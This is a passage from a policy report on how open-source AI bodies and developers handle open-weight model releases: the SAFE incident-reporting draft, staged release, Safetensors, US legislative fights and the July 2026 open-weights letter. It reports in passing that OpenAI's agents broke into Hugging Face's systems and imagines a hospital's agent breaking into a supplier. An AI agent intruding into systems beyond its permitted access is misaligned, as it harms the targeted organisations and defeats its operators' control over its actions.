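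The developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't have the logs, because other people run the model. SAFE partly solves this by inviting companies that deploy models, cloud providers and independent researchers as well as developers. If a hospital's agent, built on downloaded weights, broke into a supplier's system, the hospital could file the report, but somebody who used the same weights for a deliberate attack would not. SAFE would therefore reveal more about accidents than about misuse, which is the greater worry with open weights.

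If a member hid an incident, it might go unnoticed for some time, though the victim could report it or another member could recognise the same attack in its own logs. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) emphasises learning over blame or enforcement. Members have good reasons to keep quiet, and SAFE has no formal safe harbour, which would legally protect companies that disclose their own failures. However, Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share.

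The drafters modeled SAFE on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others. That system does offer protection, since a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can generally avoid a penalty from the US aviation regulator. NVIDIA's Justin Boitano also compared an agent's logs to a flight recorder, but flight recorders serve accident investigators, who have legal powers that SAFE would lack.

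The Hugging Face break-in shows why a voluntary system might still be useful. California officials said it fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. The break-in would clearly have been reportable under SAFE's draft terms, but OpenAI would have had no duty to report it because it isn't a member.

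OpenAI and Anthropic are willing to share sensitive security information through the Linux Foundation in other circumstances. Both back Akrites, a project the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June to find and fix flaws in critical open source software. It has a shared response team and a single confidential process for disclosing flaws. Its backers mostly report weaknesses in software they all depend on, which is much easier than reporting that their own agent attacked someone.

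The Open Secure AI Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reported. The alliance's website was still inviting comments on the SAFE draft then, and there is no sign that SAFE has since started collecting reports.

### Proposals for staged and tiered release

A staged release makes a model available to more people over time. A developer might first offer it through a programming interface, then give the weights to vetted researchers and security teams, and publish them only if nothing alarming turns up. Tiered release sets the level of access according to how dangerous the model is. A harmless model could go straight to the public, while a very dangerous one might never leave the developer's servers.

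*Beyond the Binary*, a 2025 paper from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release advanced open-weight models. It recommended basing the degree of openness on a risk assessment and evidence of safety. *Asymmetry by Design*, published the same year by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, outlined three approaches to AI that is useful for cyberattacks: promoting wide access, managing who gets access, and denying access by default. The aim was to help defenders before attackers.

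Even a short early-access stage can be worthwhile for cyber capabilities, because defenders might use those few weeks to patch the most exposed systems before attackers have the model. A delay is less useful against biological misuse, because there is usually no equivalent of a software update to distribute.

A staged release can fail because someone else releases a similar model first or because the weights leak. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest version. In August, before OpenAI had published the largest version, two computer science graduates released their own model of that size. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers whose applications it approved, but within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download.

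Staging can still be useful despite both outcomes. GPT-2 proved fairly harmless, and OpenAI used the months between releases to study how people were using the smaller versions. But sharing weights confidentially is much riskier than offering access through an interface. Developers should plan as though the weights may leak at that stage, so they have to run the serious safety tests before sharing them.

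None of the four open-source bodies is known to have adopted a staged or tiered rule for publishing weights. Partnership on AI's guidance came closest, two years before these proposals. The Linux Foundation acknowledges that developers cannot control weights after release, but argues that the right response is a stronger open ecosystem. Hugging Face already lets developers approve each person who wants to download a model, but there is no agreement on when to use such controls.

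### Which rules spread

The rules that spread furthest cost developers little and were easy to adopt without much thought.

| Attempt | Main cost to a developer | What a developer gains directly |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | A change of file format | Faster loading and safer files |
| Responsible AI Licences | Legal checks and loss of open source status | A public statement against misuse |
| Partnership on AI's guidance | Testing, and delay for frontier models | Advice, but no label or membership benefit |
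| Project Tapestry | Computing power, data descriptions and shared control | A base model it could not build alone |
| SAFE | Staff time and legal exposure | Warnings from other members' incidents |
| Staged release | Delay while competitors publish | Time to find and fix problems |

Safetensors succeeded largely because it benefited developers directly. That can't fully explain its spread, since RAILs also reached tens of thousands of repositories while offering developers much less. Both could spread automatically: updated software saved weights in the Safetensors format, and each customised model inherited its parent's licence. RAILs then declined as developers chose permissive terms for new models, which had no parent licence to inherit. Defaults can therefore spread a rule quickly, but developers will drop it if it becomes inconvenient.

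It helped that people could see breaches, but that was not enough. Many software projects dropped restrictive terms even though anyone could have noticed, because few people checked and the projects faced no consequences. The safetensors file format needed little checking.

These comparisons involve only a handful of cases, and SAFE and Tapestry are too recent to count as failures. Hugging Face's role may also matter more than the content of the rules. It coordinated BigScience, co-led BigCode, created Safetensors and helped draft SAFE. It also runs the site where most open developers publish, so it can build a rule into the upload process instead of asking each developer to sign on to it. The four open-source bodies don't control uploads. A testing norm would probably spread faster if Hugging Face added a standard field for safety results to its upload form than if a body published more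 recommendations, although developers could still leave the field blank.

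## What the bodies did when limits on open weights were debated

Between 2024 and 2026, American lawmakers and officials considered several limits on open-weight models. The open-source bodies that took a public position opposed nearly every restriction on publishing weights. They were more supportive of safety testing, although the AI Alliance opposed a law that would have made developers publish their safety plans.

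### California's bill and the 2024 consultation

California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut down any copies they controlled. The AI Alliance supported a veto, arguing that the bill would put undue burdens on open-source development and leave startups more dependent on proprietary systems. It said it supported "thoughtful AI regulation" but didn't name a rule it would accept. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The Linux Foundation and the Open Source Initiative have no known public position on it.

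Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face asked for changes instead. In their letter (Mozilla, 2024), they pointed out that developers often put legal or technical limits on an open release to keep its use lawful and safe. The bill's definition of an open-source model excluded such releases, so they urged lawmakers to broaden it and to consider working with "a body such as the Open Source Initiative". Two months later the Initiative published its own definition, which excludes any model whose licence restricts its use. Open developers were evidently willing to let the Initiative help write a rule, but its definition was narrower than the one they had requested.

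In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights. It received 332 written replies. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises many of them, including those of the AI Alliance and MLCommons. There is no known comment from the Linux Foundation.

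| Organisation | Main recommendation in 2024 |
|---|---|
| AI Alliance | Base regulation on independent research into marginal risk, and develop frameworks for managing risk |
| MLCommons | Use standard benchmarks for both open and closed models |
| Open Source Initiative | Encourage open source AI as far as possible, without limits on what people may use it for |
| EleutherAI | Avoid restricting open weights, because restrictions cost a lot and achieve comparatively little |
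| Hugging Face | Set standards for best practice in developing and deploying models |
| Partnership on AI | Match safety measures to the risk for all models, partly through voluntary frameworks |
| Meta | Set common standards for risk assessments and benchmarks |

MLCommons's safety working group included developers that published weights and others that kept them private, and MLCommons told the government there was room for both. It also had a practical reason to defend open weights, since researchers can better understand what a safety benchmark measures when they can examine the models it tests.

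In *OSI's responds to NTIA on widely available AI models* (2024), the Open Source Initiative was more candid about danger than its recommendation suggests. It wrote that openness does not automatically make a system ethical, and it acknowledged "an ongoing tension between something being open and being safe" but did not propose a way to resolve it.

NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time" but should collect evidence and be ready to act on it. The AI Alliance welcomed this approach as forward-thinking. In doing so, it accepted, at least formally, that evidence of a specific risk could one day justify a response.

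### Duties the AI Alliance would not accept

The AI Alliance explained its views in more detail when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted voluntary guidance on preventing misuse of powerful models. NIST recommended that developers be able to withdraw a model, monitor its use and moderate its behaviour after release. The AI Alliance replied, correctly in the case of downloaded copies, that these recommendations were inconsistent with the nature of open models.

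The Alliance wanted NIST to give more responsibility to the companies that build products with a model. It pointed out that the same model might summarise a restaurant's lunch menu or threats from a terrorist organisation, and that the company deploying it knows which. This approach is sensible for accidents and careless use, but it doesn't help when someone downloads the weights to do harm, since that person is also the deployer.

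The Alliance's other main complaint was that NIST expected developers to follow safety protocols that did not exist yet. It said NIST should first support research to create them, and should build on existing work, including MLCommons' safety benchmarks and the Frontier Model Forum's advice on testing. By recommending MLCommons' benchmarks, the Alliance was asking the government to adopt another open-source body's test, which is the best evidence in its record that it could support a testing norm.

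In June 2025 the AI Alliance's trade association took a harder line on New York's RAISE Act. The bill required developers of the largest models to publish a safety and security protocol, among other duties. The AI Alliance (2025) said the bill would make open developers liable for harms they could not prevent and would probably effectively ban them from releasing large open models in the state. It also objected to using training compute to decide which models the law covered, because smaller models were already competing with the largest ones.

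Those objections are serious, but the association also called the published protocol "busy work" that would do little or nothing for safety. The usual argument about open weights doesn't apply here, because a developer can publish a plan for testing a model before release without controlling downloaded copies. New York enacted a version of the bill anyway. According to The Paypers (2026), from 1 January 2027 developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Few, if any, noncommercial open developers earn that much.

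The association complained that the bill set no clear standard for a satisfactory protocol. The AI Alliance had made a similar complaint to NIST the year before. The Alliance could write such a standard itself, but it has not published one for open releases since, and its Project Tapestry still has no safety threshold.

### The letter of July 2026

People in Washington were already discussing restrictions on open models by June 2026, when Xu and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued against them in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month.

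Reports from Washington soon described possible measures against Chinese models, including trade block-lists, security warnings and an executive order. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Defense One's *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance* also quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who supported open models but warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Companies had reason to take the threat seriously. That summer the government had imposed export controls that forced two of Anthropic's closed models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

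On 24 July, a group led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter to policymakers. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including the Linux Foundation, Hugging Face, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Mozilla. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and the later list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has about 270.

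EleutherAI is on the later list, but the other five noncommercial developers introduced earlier are not. Four of those five are outside the United States, so their absence from a letter about American leadership is weak evidence of their views. The AI Alliance, MLCommons and the Open Source Initiative did not sign either.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They accept that a developer loses control of the weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that prohibition is the wrong response because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and because more people can find and fix the flaws in an open model. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

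They ask the government for four things:

- more computing power for startups and researchers
- investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks
- no "premature restrictions" on open models
- targeted action against unlawful copying of closed models, without sweeping limits on distillation

The signatories make no commitments in the letter. They speak well of benchmarking and red-teaming but don't ask developers to do either before publishing, and they propose no danger threshold. The word "premature" leaves room for later restrictions. However, the signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is difficult to combine with a withholding norm. Such a norm has to rely on test results and forecasts, because by the time an open-weight model has demonstrably caused serious harm, its developer can no longer withhold it.

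### Anthropic's reply and the statement on pacing

Axios reported that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. In its reply of 27 July, Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to misuse them.

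Amodei proposed limits on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment. He approved of recent industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Most of the noncommercial developers would probably be exempt today. He also said testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's cooperation.

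He disagreed with the letter about who benefits from wide access. He wrote that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while developing a defence would take years even in the best case. The signatories' argument is stronger for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can patch it.

Supporters of open weights often cite Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 to investigate the break-in. The case shows that a defender may need a model it can run itself, but not that defenders need open weights at the frontier, since GLM 5.2 was probably less capable than the OpenAI agents Hugging Face was investigating.

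On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,324 signatures by 2 August. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki signed it. According to Fortune (2026), so did Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment, Anca Dragan.

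The employees asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. Their request was not about open weights, but it is relevant to them because companies that agreed to slow their own work would gain less time if another developer published a similar model, as the earlier calculation on withholding showed. The statement also represented a narrower group than the bodies do, since its signers worked at frontier companies. Staff at the universities and nonprofits that publish open models have made no equivalent statement.

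OpenAI signed the open-weights letter, and its chief scientist signed the pacing statement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that AI development may one day move so fast that the world will need to pace it. These positions are compatible because a developer can oppose restrictions on today's open models and still want the means to delay a future one.

### What the four bodies said for themselves

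The Linux Foundation published its own argument on 27 July, when it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance. Under the heading "Openness is a security posture, not a liability", it compared open weights with open source software, whose users have long found and fixed flaws together. It also wanted people to pay more attention to the software that connects a model to tools and limits what the model can do, and less to the model alone.

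The comparison with software is only partly convincing. Fixing a bug in an open source program protects everyone who installs the update, but people who want a model that can help them build a weapon will keep the old version.

The foundation qualified its argument more than the letter's signatories did. It wrote that "openness alone does not guarantee trust" and that AI still needs rigorous testing, strong safeguards and clear governance. It told policymakers that the important distinction was between systems that are "transparent and secure" and those that are "opaque and unexamined". By that standard, a developer that publishes weights without describing the data or reporting safety results has released something fairly opaque. The foundation's reasoning could justify norms for disclosure and testing, but it has not asked its members to adopt either as a condition of release.

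The Open Source Initiative also responded in July, writing in *Openness Made All of This Possible* that American restrictions would not make Chinese models disappear and would only stop American researchers from studying them. It favoured labelling and evaluating open models and investing in evaluation research. It also conceded that, given what the models can now do, "a more mindful approach in how we develop and release them" was sensible. This is the nearest the Initiative has come to endorsing a norm about release decisions, but it did not explain what the approach would involve.

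The Initiative weakened its case by citing research that found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. The claim is hard to accept for misuse in general, because users can easily remove an open model's safeguards, though the added harm may have been small so far.

On 15 September the Open Source Initiative joined the Open Forum for AI, a university-led group based at Carnegie Mellon, in calling for more American open models. *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), by the Initiative's policy team, describes the joint statement as a request for more "focus, investment, and collaboration" from industry, universities and government. The Initiative presented open models as a source of competition, local control and lower costs. Its announcement doesn't mention testing or any condition on release.

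The AI Alliance has made no known statement about the July dispute, which is surprising for a body whose trade association exists partly to defend open models. Its founders, IBM and Meta, signed the letter, so its silence probably doesn't indicate disagreement. MLCommons' last known position on open weights is its 2024 comment.

### Washington after the letter

On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing advanced models before release. Companies would submit models voluntarily, and open models would be exempt (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) added that the framework covered closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities. An open model might face review later if its capabilities increased sharply.

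Later that month, Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House's list of fifteen critical technologies for national security also left out open-weight AI. By mid-October, the administration had still not published the testing framework, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls could still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

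There is no sign that a ban on Chinese open weights followed, and Moonshot went on to release Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

Because of the exemption, American open developers have no federal test to take before release, even a voluntary one, so a body that offered a test would fill a gap. But trade groups often accept voluntary rules to avoid stricter laws, and a stricter law is now less likely, so the bodies have less reason to offer a release norm than they did in July.

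### Sponsors, principles and withholding

A sceptic would say that these bodies will never adopt a norm of withholding weights because they campaign for openness with money from companies that profit from it. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that a company's position can be predicted in part from how it makes money. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them, as Shepard (2026) also notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*.

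The bodies' finances fit this argument. Six of the eight companies with guaranteed seats on the Agentic AI Foundation's board signed the letter, all except Anthropic and Bloomberg. The Open Source Initiative's executive director promised to "keep fighting to defend Open Source" in its August newsletter (O'Brien, 2026, *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever*). The same issue named Amazon's cloud business as a new or renewing sponsor and listed the letter under news from sponsors.

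However, Google and OpenAI both signed the letter even though they earn far more from closed models than from open ones, so money explains less of the support than it seems to. Their support may have been partly for show. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made clear on 23 July that he did not support a ban but stopped short of saying so directly. Signing also required little of the two companies, since the letter didn't oblige them to publish anything.

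EleutherAI has no comparable commercial interest, yet it signed the letter and had opposed restrictions in 2024. The Open Source Initiative's sponsors have no vote, and its objection to limits on use comes from a definition of open source software that is more than twenty-five years old. Its position would probably be much the same without them. Principle may be a bigger obstacle to withholding weights than sponsorship, and it is harder to remove by changing sponsors.

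Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since it sells closed models that compete with cheap open ones. Its call for testing therefore deserves the same suspicion as Nvidia's call for openness. An industry forum would have the same problem, because five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed the letter. In both cases it is better to judge the arguments and watch what the organisations do when a rule goes against their funders' interests.

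The sceptic would be wrong if one of the bodies adopted a danger threshold for its members' releases or publicly asked a major sponsor to delay a model. None of the four is known to have done either. But none has publicly rejected a voluntary threshold, and opposing a government ban is weaker evidence for the sceptic's view than rejecting a voluntary threshold would be.

### Opposing bans while accepting tests

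The more hopeful view is that open developers would accept release rules only from bodies they trust to defend openness. Campaigning against bans would then give the Linux Foundation or the Open Source Initiative the credibility to ask for tests and incident reports. An organisation that had supported a ban would be unlikely to persuade EleutherAI to follow its advice.

Opposing limits on open weights is compatible with supporting safety testing. Anthropic opposes a ban and wants mandatory testing, and the AI Alliance fought SB 1047 while recommending MLCommons' benchmarks to NIST. The 2024 letter from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face is some evidence that they trust the Open Source Initiative, but they wanted its help with a definition, which is much less demanding than a safety rule.

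Trust in an open-source body may help a norm spread, but open developers have accepted rules without it. Mistral AI signed the European Union's Code of Practice, and the Technology Innovation Institute signed the Seoul commitments, both of which governments organised. Developers also adopted the Safetensors file format because Hugging Face built it into software they already used.

The AI Alliance's response to the RAISE Act is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the hopeful view. If the Alliance objected only to losing control over release, it had no need to dismiss a published safety protocol. Its defenders can answer that it opposed a vague law with penalties, and that a voluntary standard written by developers would be different. But the Alliance has not written such a standard, which makes that answer less persuasive.

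If a body proposed a cheap, clearly defined safety test for open releases and its own members ignored it, that would count against the hopeful view that these bodies can coordinate releases. Regular use of the test would support that view, especially if the users included developers that had refused to submit to a government or an industry forum. The most convincing evidence would be a developer delaying the release of a leading open-weight model because of a body's test, but no such delay is known so far.
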